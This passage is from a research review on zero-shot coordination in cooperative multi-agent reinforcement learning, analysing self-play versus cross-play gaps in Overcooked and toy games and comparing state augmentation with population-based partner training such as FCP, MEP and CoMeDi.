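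In other cases, agents stall because they have never learned a job that their training partners always did. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, trained agents with partners taken from self-play runs. When these partners played with copies of themselves, about 80 percent of the recorded cooking actions were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, so the agents trained with them rarely had to handle onions. The researchers then paired these agents with a scripted partner that only fetched dishes and served soup. The agents put almost no onions in the pot, and the pairs scored zero in all five training runs.

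Unfamiliar states explain only part of this failure. The agents were familiar with an empty pot at the start of the game, and leaving the onions to the partner had always been the right response. The situation became unusual only later, when the pot was still empty and neither player was filling it. The self-play partners also performed the task poorly. They earned rewards for each part of it, and serving made up roughly 0 percent of the recorded actions for all 20 partners. Weak training may therefore have contributed as much to the failure as a lack of variety.

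### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues invented a small game in which a lack of experience is enough to cause failure. One agent, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. The other, Bob, cannot see the pet but sees which of 2*N* light bulbs comes on, and then guesses the pet. Both agents gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

The buttons are numbered from 0 to *N* − 1. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* if the pet is a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 if it is a dog. Even-numbered bulbs therefore mean a cat and odd-numbered bulbs mean a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Bob can guess correctly every time without knowing Alice's habits.

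In self-play, though, Bob has no need to find this rule. Suppose Alice always presses button 3. Bob then sees only bulbs 6 and 7, and the pair gets a perfect score once Bob has learned what those two mean. Now a new Alice presses buttons at random. With probability 1/*N*, Alice presses button 3 and Bob earns 10 points. Otherwise a bulb comes on that Bob has never seen. If Bob's guess is then as likely to be wrong as right, it is worth nothing on average. The expected score is

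$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot 10+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\cdot 0=\frac{10}{N}.$$

With ten buttons, that is 1 point instead of 10.

Individual pairs can do much better or worse than this average. Suppose the new Alice always presses button 5, and Bob has a fixed but arbitrary answer for each of that button's two bulbs. There is a one in four chance that both answers are right and the pair scores 10 every time, and the same chance that both are wrong and the pair loses 10 every time. Otherwise Bob gets one pet right and the other wrong, and the pair averages zero. Some strangers will therefore succeed by luck, even though Bob has no useful experience of these bulbs.

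Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with new ones. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random. This Bob got perfect scores with the Alice from every self-play pair. It had seen every bulb in training because its partner was random, and the right answer for each bulb was the same with every partner. It could have learned the 2*N* answers one by one, without discovering the rule about odd and even numbers.

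That guarantee doesn't hold in the Overcooked kitchens. An agent can't practise in every state of Counter Circuit, so it has to generalise from the ones it meets. The best move in a kitchen can also depend on what the partner will do next, which is never true of the right guess in the Button Game.

### The Cat-Dog game

The Button Game is a variation on the Cat-Dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Agents fail in the Cat-Dog game for a different reason. Alice again sees the pet and Bob can guess it. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. But there is only one light bulb, and Alice can turn it on or leave it off whichever pet she sees. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5 points.

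Self-play finds a code that earns the full 10 points, but the code may be "on means dog" half the time and "on means cat" the other half. Two agents score 10 together if they use the same code and −10 if they use opposite codes, so unfamiliar partners average zero if both codes are equally common. Removing the barrier guarantees −5 + 10 = 5 points with any partner that understands the game, so it is the better choice when the two agents have not agreed on a code. Self-play does not settle on it because a private code earns twice as much.

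Hu and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play. About half of the pairings scored 10, and the rest scored −10. More experience of the game's states would not have helped, because every agent that uses a code has already seen the bulb both on and off many times. What Bob can infer from the light depends on Alice's policy, whereas in the Button Game the wiring determines what each bulb means.

Training with a random partner solves the Button Game but not this one. When Hu and colleagues trained agents to do their best with random partners, the agents ended the game. The light carries no information if Alice switches it at random, and she gains nothing by giving up points to remove the barrier if Bob will guess at random anyway. The 2021 paper introduced a method that did find the 5-point solution. It trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if they had been random but to expect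 sensible play from then on.

The problem also arises among agents that have not trained in the game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave large language models written rules for the Cat-Dog game and told them to aim for a high score with independent partners. Pairings of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted a light as meaning a dog, and each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution. A narrow set of states from self-play can't explain these failures, because the models had not learned a routine through self-play in this game.

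In the original Overcooked, both players see everything, so neither has to signal hidden information as Alice does. Gessler and colleagues argue that this leaves little room for serious disagreement. Two capable agents could each work out the best joint plans from the current state and would fail only if they chose plans that clashed immediately. Even then, both would see the result and could choose again.

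But agents that see everything can still fail with unfamiliar partners. Kang and colleagues tested four agents that could see the whole of a small grid, started in the middle and had to reach four different goals. Agents trained through ordinary self-play scored 990 with their training partners but 77.4 with unfamiliar ones. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the goals, and separate training runs can settle on different ones. These different conventions may not fully explain the failure, since a flexible agent would notice that another was heading for its goal and go elsewhere. Agents that have always divided the goals without conflict may never have had to do this.

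### Telling the causes of a gap apart

Gessler and colleagues list three possible sources of an SP-XP gap. The first is poor optimisation, when training is unstable or gets stuck on a mediocre strategy. The second is brittleness, when a policy is excellent in its usual states but fails in others. The third is a clash of conventions, when each agent plays well but their choices are incompatible.

Poor optimisation is the easiest to spot because it also lowers an agent's self-play score, but it can still widen the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Suppose nine out of ten agents score 200 with themselves and with each other, while the tenth scores zero with everyone, including a copy of itself. The self-play average is 180. The weak agent takes part in 18 of the 90 cross-play pairings, so the cross-play average is 72 × 200 / 90 = 160. The gap is 20 points even though the other nine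 agents work together perfectly. In a cross-play matrix, the weak agent's row and column are low, including the cell on the diagonal.

Scores alone can't reliably distinguish brittleness from a clash of conventions. Strangers average a tenth of the self-play score both in the lever game, where they have a one in ten chance of choosing the same lever, and in the Button Game with ten buttons. To do better, agents in the lever game would have to agree on a choice, whereas Bob in the Button Game only has to learn what the other bulbs mean. A matrix with clear groups of compatible agents is also ambiguous, because the members of a group may share a convention or may have learned similar routes and so rarely surprise each other.

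A better test is to change the players in the middle of a game. When agents A and B get stuck together, a researcher can save that state and continue the game from it with two copies of A, then again with two copies of B. If the agents have recurrent networks, the researcher also has to choose the hidden states they start with.

| Who recovers from the saved state | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
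| Copies of A and copies of B both recover | A and B clash over how to play |
| Only copies of B recover | A cannot handle the state |
| Only copies of A recover | B cannot handle the state |
| Neither pair recovers | Both agents are brittle, or the position is very hard |

A planning program could help with the last case by showing whether the position allows further deliveries. The researcher would also need to try many saved states and watch the games, since two copies of A may recover only because one does all the work while the other stays stuck.

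A training method called CoMeDi uses a similar switch, though not to diagnose failures. It trains partners with different conventions by rewarding each new partner for playing well with itself and badly with the existing partners. As Teiletche and colleagues explain, a new partner could earn this reward by learning to fail whenever a game looked unfamiliar. To prevent this, CoMeDi adds "mixed play". The new partner starts a game with an existing one, and at a random moment a copy of the new partner replaces the existing one. Only the reward after that moment counts, so the new partner has to play well from states it reached with a different partner.

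With mixed play, a low score between the two partners does not necessarily reflect a genuinely different convention, although Teiletche and colleagues say it does. Mixed play trains only the new partner to handle these states, so the existing one may still fail in them, which would lower the score without any clash of conventions.

Agents trained with soft actor-critic estimate how much reward will follow each action, and a low estimate can also be a sign that an agent is in trouble. Lan and colleagues examined these estimates when one agent took over a Humanoid from another. The estimate averaged 103 in states where the new agent later fell and 305 where it stayed up, compared with 590 in its own states. The estimates varied a lot, so a single low one is weak evidence. In Overcooked, though, a sharp drop just before a pair gets stuck would suggest that the agent had entered a state it did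 not know how to handle.

A partnership can fail for more than one reason at once. In Coordination Ring, two agents may have learned conflicting conventions, so that they travel in opposite directions. When they meet head-on, they may be in a state that neither saw in self-play, where its copy always went the same way round. An agent with experience of such meetings would step back or turn round, and the pair would lose only a few steps. Without that experience, the two may block each other for the rest of the game. Broader experience could then have saved the partnership even though the agents' conventions conflicted. To test how much broader experience helps, Gessler and colleagues gave self-play agents a wider range of starting states but never trained them with strangers.

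## Adding states from cross-play to self-play training

The experiment compares two groups of ten agents in each of the five standard layouts. Gessler and colleagues trained the first group with ordinary self-play, starting every game from the usual position. They trained the second with state-augmented self-play, which starts games from states that arose when the ten agents played with each other. If most failures with unfamiliar partners come from inexperience with such states, the second group should do much better in cross-play.

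### How the algorithm works

Training takes place in ten rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The agents play games in every pairing, without learning from them.
2. The algorithm saves every tenth state of those games in one shared pool, called the buffer.
3. Each agent trains in self-play. Each of its games starts from a state picked at random from the buffer.

The algorithm then empties the buffer and refills it with games between the improved agents. The first buffer comes from untrained networks, so its chefs wander more or less at random. Later buffers contain games between agents that can cook but have different habits.

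Agents in both groups trained for 10 million time steps each, with the same network and PPO settings. Each agent in the second group trained for about 1 million steps per round, or 2,500 games if each game lasts 400 steps.

Suppose *M* is the set of pairings that fill the buffer. Ignoring the fact that the algorithm keeps only every tenth state, the chance that a training game starts in state *s*₀ is

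$$B(s_0)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} d_{\pi_i,\pi_j}(s_0).$$

This distribution replaces *H* in Knott and colleagues' diverse starts. *H* came from games between people and stayed the same throughout training. The other agents affect only *B*, because both chefs follow π<sub>i</sub> from the first step of agent *i*'s training games.

Suppose, for example, that two agents in Counter Circuit meet head-on at step 60 and block each other for the rest of the game. They are stuck in 34 of the 40 states saved from that game. In the next round, each of the ten agents will sometimes start a game from one of these states, paired with a copy of itself. One network controls both chefs, so the agent practises getting out from either side. At first it may stay stuck and earn no reward, but if a random move frees the pair and a delivery follows, training makes that move more likely.

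A failed game can therefore supply many starting states, and an agent spends the most time in the ones it handles worst. But the agents practice the normal opening less. If the buffer includes the first state of each game, only about one training game in 40 starts there.

### Why the agents train only with copies

If the ten agents had trained with each other, they could easily have scored well in cross-play, but the scores would have been hard to interpret. In the lever game, ten agents that practised together would soon all pull the same lever. Their perfect cross-play scores would then come from this shared convention rather than from any improvement in dealing with strangers.

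State augmentation could not produce that agreement, because every lever game starts in the same state. Agents from different runs would still mostly pull different levers. But in the Button Game, starting some games with an unfamiliar bulb already lit would teach Bob what that bulb means. The method should therefore help when agents lack experience of certain states, but do little when they only need to agree on an arbitrary choice. Gessler and colleagues rely on this difference when they attribute the improvement to state coverage.

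The difference is less clear in Overcooked than in these two games. An agent that starts in a head-on standstill with its copy might learn that the left chef should step back, while another agent might learn that the right chef should. When these two agents meet, both may step back or both may stay put. They still disagree, but less than before, and they can settle it by trying again. Self-play from unusual states teaches an agent to recover with a partner that follows the same policy, and the cross-play test measures how often this is enough to recover with a different partner.

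### Results in the five layouts

Gessler and colleagues tested every pairing within each group over 500 games. The table shows the average scores.

| Layout | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Gap | Augmented SP | Augmented XP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
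| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Ordinary self-play agents already worked well with unfamiliar partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, so their cross-play scores had little room to improve. Gessler and colleagues suggest that these layouts have few high-scoring strategies, so agents from separate runs encounter mostly familiar states when paired. In the other three layouts, state augmentation raised cross-play scores by 102, 55 and 81 points.

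A small gap does not show that agents have broad experience. Carroll and colleagues' published agents stalled in Cramped Room when a person put plates on the counters. Agents that all carry plates straight to the pot would never produce such states, so their games would neither test them on these states nor add the states to the buffer. State augmentation prepares agents for the disturbances that similar agents cause. The experiment included no human partners, so it did not measure how well the augmented agents would cope with people.

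The averages also hide how the failures were distributed. In Forced Coordination, some ordinary pairings did as well as agents playing with their own copies, while others delivered less than one soup per game. If 62 of the 90 cross-play pairings scored 200 and 28 scored zero, the average would be

$$\frac{62\times 200+28\times 0}{90}\approx 138,$$

which is the reported score, although no pairing would have scored anywhere near it. The real scores were less extreme. This invented split has a standard deviation of about 93, compared with the reported 70, so some pairings must have scored somewhere in between.

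State augmentation mainly helped the worst pairings. Gessler and colleagues found no complete failures among the augmented agents in any layout. The standard deviation of the cross-play scores fell from 70 to 21 in Forced Coordination, from 72 to 50 in Coordination Ring and from 57 to 38 in Counter Circuit. For someone working with one of these agents, preventing failures matters more than raising the average score, because a failed pairing might deliver no soup at all.

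### How much of the gap closed

Gessler and colleagues write that their method can "nearly close the SP-XP gap across all layouts" and that the gap is "largely attributable to poor state coverage". Their scores fully support this only in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87 percent. It shrank by 58 percent in Counter Circuit and 40 percent in Coordination Ring. The sum of the three gaps shrank by 57 percent. The abstract on the conference website is slightly more cautious than the paper, stating that the results "suggest" the conclusion rather than "show" it.

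The percentages are low partly because self-play scores rose too. In Coordination Ring, the average self-play score rose from 214 to 269, so the augmented agents' cross-play score was compared with a higher target. Their cross-play score of 198 is 16 points below the original self-play score, whereas the ordinary agents' score of 96 was 118 points below it.

| Layout | Reduction in the SP-XP gap | Reduction in the shortfall from the original self-play score |
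|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 40% | 86% |
| Forced Coordination | 87% | 90% |
| Counter Circuit | 58% | 78% |

The second measure fits the word "largely" much better, but it counts any general improvement in cooking as progress with unfamiliar partners. The first can make a method look worse because it improves self-play. Neither measures what share of failures inexperience caused.

The remaining gap in Coordination Ring may also reflect differences in skill. About half of the augmented agents scored much as before with their copies, while some found routines worth around 300 points. Suppose five agents score 220 with their copies and five score 320, and the faster routine works only if both chefs use it. The self-play average is 270. Only 20 of the 90 cross-play pairings have two fast agents, and the other 70 score 220, so the cross-play average is about 242. The gap is 28 points even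 though every pair cooks competently. The actual gap was 71 points, so such differences could explain part of it but probably not all.

### What the shared buffer may have taught

All ten augmented agents drew their starting states from the same buffer, and Gessler and colleagues then tested them with the partners whose games had filled it. They don't discuss this problem, but it affects what the experiment can show about both unfamiliar partners and conventions.

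Zero-shot coordination assumes that designers work separately, so they could not pool states from games between their agents in every round of training. The augmented agents never trained together, but this pooling prepared them for each other's habits in particular. They were therefore not entirely unfamiliar with each other, while the ordinary agents were. A stricter test would run the procedure twice, with separate buffers, and pair agents from the first run with agents from the second. Gessler and colleagues report no such test.

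The buffer could also have led the agents towards common conventions. Gessler and colleagues argue that training only in self-play prevents this, but a saved state often reflects how the players reached it. Suppose seven of the ten agents in Coordination Ring travel clockwise. Many saved states will then have both chefs well placed to continue clockwise. The other three agents start many games from these states, and may earn more by continuing clockwise than by turning both chefs round. If one of them switches to clockwise, the next buffer will contain even more clockwise play. After ten rounds, the agents could largely agree on a direction without having trained together.

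This possibility matters most in Coordination Ring, because Gessler and colleagues attribute the ordinary agents' failures there to the existence of two equally good strategies. If five agents used each strategy and agents could work only with others using the same one, 40 of the 90 pairings would succeed. If those pairings matched the self-play score of 214 and the rest scored zero, the cross-play average would be about 95, close to the reported 96. The match is partly a coincidence, since such a clean split would produce a standard deviation of about 106 instead of 72, and many of the weak pairings delivered a few soups. But the calculation shows that incompatible conventions could also produce the ordinary agents' average.

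If the augmented agents, whose self-play score was 269, were split in the same way, their cross-play average would be about 120. It was 198, so either more of them had come to use the same strategy or they had learned to work with a partner that used the other one. Only the second explanation depends on which states the agents had experienced. Recording each agent's direction of travel at the end of every round would help to distinguish the two explanations.

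Another useful control would give each agent its own buffer of states, generated at random or by its earlier versions. If cross-play performance improved as much as with states from cross-play, the agents would have benefited from variety in general and not from information about their future partners. Otherwise, either the particular states or the shared conventions would have mattered.

### Whether the agents simply became better cooks

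Starting in the middle of a game can also help an agent discover a better routine. An agent that starts with two onions in the pot is much closer to its first delivery than one with an empty kitchen. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses stored mid-game states for this purpose in games where players have hidden information. The states come from players that can move and aim competently but don't need a good strategy. As in the Overcooked experiment, only the starting position changes, and the agents still train through self-play.

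Better exploration would explain why the augmented agents scored higher with their own copies, by 55 points in Coordination Ring and 21 in Counter Circuit. More skilled agents usually score higher with strangers too. As a rough estimate, if cross-play scores had risen in proportion to self-play scores, they would have increased by about 25 points in Coordination Ring, from 96 to 121, and by about 8 in Counter Circuit, from 59 to 67. Those increases are about a quarter and a tenth of the actual gains. Most of the improvement with strangers therefore needs another explanation, unless a small increase in skill raises scores with strangers far more than scores with copies.

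In Forced Coordination, the clearest case, the cross-play score rose from 138 to 193 while the self-play score hardly changed, from 199 to 200. The agents failed far less often with each other, though they had not found a more productive routine to use with their copies. This is evidence against better exploration as the explanation. It does not prove that experience of the added states was responsible, because the shared buffer could also have made the agents' habits more similar.

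### Ordinary self-play in another study

The size of the improvement also depends on how well the ordinary agents did, which varies between studies. Kang and colleagues trained ten ordinary self-play agents in each of the same layouts as a baseline for their method, state blocking. They too used PPO and the JaxMARL software library, but got very different results.

| Layout | SP, Gessler and colleagues | XP, Gessler and colleagues | SP, Kang and colleagues | XP, Kang and colleagues |
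|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 253 | 187 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 500 | 499 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 158 | 32 |

In Forced Coordination, agents trained with ordinary self-play in both studies scored about 200 with copies of themselves. With unfamiliar partners, Kang and colleagues' agents scored 10, or one soup every two games, while Gessler and colleagues' scored 138. This 128-point difference is more than twice the 55 points that state augmentation added in this layout.

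In Cramped Room, Kang and colleagues found a gap of 66 points, while Gessler and colleagues found almost none, so the layout alone can't explain the small gap. Agents with nearly the same self-play score can still differ in ways that affect how well they play with an unfamiliar partner, even though Cramped Room may have few high-scoring strategies.

The two studies' agents must have learned different routines in Asymmetric Advantages. If both studies used games of 400 steps, a score of 500 means 25 soups, or one every 16 steps. A soup cooks for 20 steps, so Kang and colleagues' agents must have used both pots. A score of 278 means about 14 soups, or one every 29 steps, which two agents could manage with a single pot. Gessler and colleagues mention that their later agents, which had a different network with memory, used both pots in this layout and in Coordination Ring, which earlier agents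 had struggled to do.

Results on Coordination Ring are more evidence that skill does not explain the benefit of state augmentation. Kang and colleagues' ordinary agents scored 287 when paired with their own copies, while the augmented agents scored 269. With unfamiliar partners, the ordinary agents scored only 41 and the augmented agents scored 198. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies differed in several other ways.

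Kang and colleagues trained their agents for 30 million steps instead of 10 million and gave them networks with memory. The longer training may have given each agent more time to settle into a narrow routine. Memory gives an agent another way to go wrong, because a stranger's play can produce an unfamiliar history even when the current state is familiar. The two teams also used different learning rates and randomness settings, and neither study varied these settings separately to find out which ones changed the cross-play scores.

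The randomness setting is an especially likely cause. PPO usually adds a small bonus for keeping an agent's action probabilities spread out, and the entropy coefficient sets the size of this bonus. Gessler and colleagues used 0.04, and Kang and colleagues 0.01. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, varied this coefficient in ordinary self-play and found a "massive influence" on cross-play scores, including in Overcooked. Higher values generally brought cross-play scores closer to self-play scores. The baselines fit this pattern, since the agents trained with 0.04 had the smaller gap in every layout.

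The gap is therefore a poor measure of what is wrong with self-play in general. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of it to state coverage, but they are explaining the gap that one set of training choices produced. State augmentation might narrow the larger gaps in Kang and colleagues' study by even more points, or it might fail there because the agents' habits differ too much for each to practise recovering from the others' play.

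### How certain the averages are

Cross-play averages are less certain than averages of 90 independent scores would be, because each agent takes part in 18 of the 90 pairings. One unusual training run can therefore change a fifth of the data. Forkel and colleagues point out that researchers often calculate the error as if all the scores were independent. They propose using each agent in only one pair, so ten agents would provide five independent measurements.

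In Forced Coordination, the ordinary agents' cross-play scores had a standard deviation of 70. If this is the spread across pairings, treating all 90 as independent gives a standard error of 70/√90, or about 7 points. Using only five pairs that share no agents gives 70/√5, or about 31 points. The standard error of the reported average probably lies between these values, because the other pairings add some information.

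Even with the larger errors, the gains in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit are each about 2.6 times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in Forced Coordination is only about 1.7 times its standard error. These calculations also depend on the augmented agents being independent, which is doubtful because of the shared buffer. In a sense, Gessler and colleagues ran state augmentation only once in each layout, with ten agents in that run.

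### Implementation details and replication

Cross-play usually pairs agents that come from the same code. Agents from separate designers, who would make different choices about the network and training, might fail together even if agents from one design work well together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this with the cooperative card game Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained their agents with Other-Play, the method for avoiding arbitrary conventions that Hu and colleagues had tested in Hanabi.

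They built 22 versions of the method and trained eight agents with each. The versions differed in details such as network type, entropy coefficient, learning-rate schedule and weight initialization. The researchers dropped the 11 versions that scored too low in self-play. Among the other 11, the different implementation details did not make partners any less compatible. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version (95 percent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with partners from other versions (4.75 to 4.94).

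This is encouraging for cross-play as a test, but it does not explain the differences between the Overcooked baselines. Wolski and colleagues asked whether agents from different versions work together as well as agents from the same version. The two Overcooked studies each paired only their own agents, and they show that separate research teams can get very different scores from nominally the same method. Other-Play, unlike ordinary self-play, is also designed to make separate runs compatible. The dropped versions included all those without a memory, whereas the agents in Gessler and colleagues' main experiment had no memory.

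The Yokai study does support looking at more than the averages. Its cross-play scores tended to fall into distinct clusters, as the scores in Forced Coordination also seem to have done. In one version, three of the eight agents were clearly weaker than the rest. If every agent plays with every other, at least one of those three is in 36 of the 56 pairings, or 64 percent, although they make up 38 percent of the agents.

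No independent group appears to have repeated the state-augmentation experiment in the original layouts, although Gessler et al. published their code. Kang et al. and Zhang et al. compare their own methods with several others in Overcooked, but not with this one. Chirra et al. include it in a comparison, but they use the newer version of the game and take the scores from the original paper. Repeating the experiment with Kang et al.'s training settings would be especially informative, because the baseline cross-play score of ordinary agents in Forced Coordination would then be 10 instead of 138.

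## Training with a population of different partners

In state augmentation, an agent starts from an unusual state but still plays with a copy of itself, so the pair may soon return to its routine. A partner that leaves dishes on counters throughout the game has a more lasting effect. The agent also learns what such a partner tends to do next, which it can't learn from a starting state alone.

Suppose an agent π trains with *K* partners, μ₁ to μ<sub>K</sub>, and each game uses one of them at random. Its state distribution in training is

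$$d^{\mathrm{pop}}_{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_{\pi,\mu_k}(s).$$

Every game can start in the usual position. The variety comes from the partner's policy, which influences the state at every step.

This kind of training usually has two stages. Researchers first build the population and freeze it, so that the partners stop learning. They then train a new agent to get the highest average score with the whole population:

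$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi,\mu_k),$$

where *J*(π, μ<sub>k</sub>) is the expected score of the agent with partner *k*. The result is a best response to the population. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them. If all the agents learned together, they would tend to settle on one shared way of playing, and much of the variety would disappear.

Training with a population exposes an agent to new states and new conventions at the same time. In Coordination Ring, an agent trained with both clockwise and anticlockwise partners encounters more states, but it also learns that partners differ in direction. Better scores with unfamiliar partners after population training are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of state diversity than better scores after varying only the starting states.

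### Different seeds and earlier checkpoints

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced the simplest of these methods, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed. From each run they kept three checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network: one from before training, one that earned about half the final reward, and one from the end. The different seeds were meant to produce partners with different conventions, and the checkpoints were meant to vary their skill.

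The checkpoints were essential. The table shows average deliveries in 540-step games across the five standard layouts. The human proxy is again a model trained to imitate human play, and the untrained partners are networks with random weights.

| Test partner | FCP with checkpoints | FCP with fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill and design | 11.2 | 6.9 |
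| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The smaller number of partners in the version without checkpoints, 32 instead of 96, does not explain the difference. FCP agents trained with only 12 partners, from four seeds and including checkpoints, still made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy. Deliveries rose to 10.6 with 32 seeds and hardly changed with more seeds.

The 32 fully trained partners already came from 32 separate runs, so the checkpoints mainly added less skilled play. An untrained partner wanders, gets in the way and leaves almost all the cooking to the agent. To get any reward, the agent has to learn every job it can reach and keep working in states that skilled pairs rarely produce. This fits the state-diversity explanation better than the view that agents mainly need exposure to more conventions. However, the agent may also have learned not to rely on its partner, which has as much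 to do with behaviour as with states.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with the agents. Teams with FCP agents delivered more soup than teams with self-play agents, with agents trained with a model of human play, or with agents from a population that had learned together (p < .001 in each comparison). People spent much of the game standing still, which the self-play agents' partners had rarely done in training. The FCP agents used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents used one pot much more than the other.

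A population built from different seeds and checkpoints can still lack a whole way of playing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many extra moves. All the self-play runs converged on onion soup, and an FCP agent trained with the resulting partners spoiled the tomato soups a human partner was trying to make. More seeds would not have helped much, because the extra moves discouraged tomato soup in every run.

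### A bonus for acting differently

Instead of relying on chance differences between runs, *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) rewards the partners for variety. Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP) averages the partners' action probabilities in each state and adds a bonus for the entropy of that average. The bonus is high when the population as a whole spreads its choices over many actions. As Teiletche and colleagues explain, it has two parts:

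$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\mu)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathcal{H}(\mu_k)+\mathrm{JSD}(\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_K).$$

Here μ̄ is the average policy and 𝓗 is entropy. The first part measures the partners' own randomness, and the second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much their policies differ.

Suppose two partners reach a fork. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is 50:50, and its entropy of about 0.69 comes entirely from their disagreement. If both choose at random, the entropy is the same but comes entirely from the randomness of each partner's choice. The two populations get the same bonus and lead the agent to the same places, but only the first contains partners with consistent habits that the agent could learn to recognise.

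MEP also changes the second stage by picking difficult partners more often. Under a plain average, an agent can neglect a difficult partner if it does well enough with the others. In the version that Teiletche and colleagues used, four partners ranked from easiest to hardest appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of games.

### Partners that score badly with one another

A bonus for different actions can reward differences that hardly matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of chefs that divide the work in the same way but take different routes. If the pairs swapped a chef, both could still cook well. Sarkar and colleagues therefore judge variety by cross-play scores, so a new partner that plays well with an existing one adds little to the population.

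Their method, CoMeDi, builds the population one partner at a time. The new partner μ<sub>n</sub> maximises

$$J(\mu_n,\mu_n)-\alpha J(\mu_n,\mu^*)+\beta J_M(\mu_n,\mu^*),$$

where μ* is the existing partner that it plays best with, *J*<sub>M</sub> is the score in mixed play, and α and β are weights. Without mixed play, the easiest way to score badly with μ* is to recognise it and sabotage the game.

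A new partner can score well with its copy and badly with existing partners by using a secret signal, which Sarkar and colleagues call a handshake. For example, the new partner starts each game by putting a plate in a strange place. Its copy has learned to pick the plate up, and the two then cook normally. An existing partner leaves the plate there, so the new partner detects that it isn't playing with its copy and stops cooperating. The signal takes a few steps in self-play but brings the cross-play score close to zero. The population then seems varied, although all the partners may cook in the same way after the handshake.

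Mixed play makes the plate's strange position an unreliable signal, because copies of the new partner take over both chefs partway through the game. The plate may still be in that position when the two copies have to cook together, so a partner that sabotages the game when it sees the plate would lose its own reward.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players move along a line of five places and earn points for landing together. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so it is a clear sign of sabotage. Without mixed play, a player stepped off in 16 percent of cross-play games. With β at 0.5, this never happened, and the new partner got a perfect score with its copy. But with β at 1, the new partner played exactly as the existing one did in 24 percent of games. Too much mixed play can therefore reduce the variety the method is meant to create.

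Mixed play resembles state augmentation, since both continue self-play from states that arose with another agent. State augmentation does this to make the final agent more capable, while CoMeDi does it to discourage the training partners from sabotaging games. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, make the connection explicit by replacing mixed play with simulated self-play that starts from stored cross-play states. They compared three methods in a task where two agents meet at one of four landmarks and can sabotage the game by leaving the area. The sabotage rate averaged 59 percent for LIPO, which trains agents to score low in cross-play but doesn't use mixed play, 9 percent for CoMeDi and about 1 percent for their method.

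In Overcooked, the partners that Loo and colleagues produced were also less compatible with one another, averaging 0.42 dishes per game together, compared with 2.80 for CoMeDi's partners and 1.32 for LIPO's. An agent trained with them did well with new partners made by the same method, but did worse than agents trained with LIPO or CoMeDi populations when the new partners came from those two methods. Less compatible partners therefore do not necessarily represent more of the partners an agent will meet.

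### What people's games with CoMeDi revealed

Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play with four agents for 40 seconds at a time. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent and its human partners delivered an average of 3.68 dishes, compared with 2.08 for the self-play agent and 2.48 for an agent trained without mixed play. Another eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human player. CoMeDi also did better than self-play in Cramped Room, averaging 4.72 dishes compared with 3.68.

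The researchers also classified the situations in the Coordination Ring games by which of CoMeDi's eight training conventions they most resembled. Just under half clearly matched one convention. For 20 of the 25 people, the most frequent match was the convention that ordinary self-play had found, so conflicting conventions probably don't explain most of the self-play agent's poor results. An agent that knew only the self-play convention could still have failed whenever a person departed from it, and no one followed a single convention throughout.

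Other reasons are possible. The classification used games with the CoMeDi agent, which may have steered people towards that convention. The CoMeDi agent also performed better, averaging 5.36 dishes when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 3.47 for the self-play agent.

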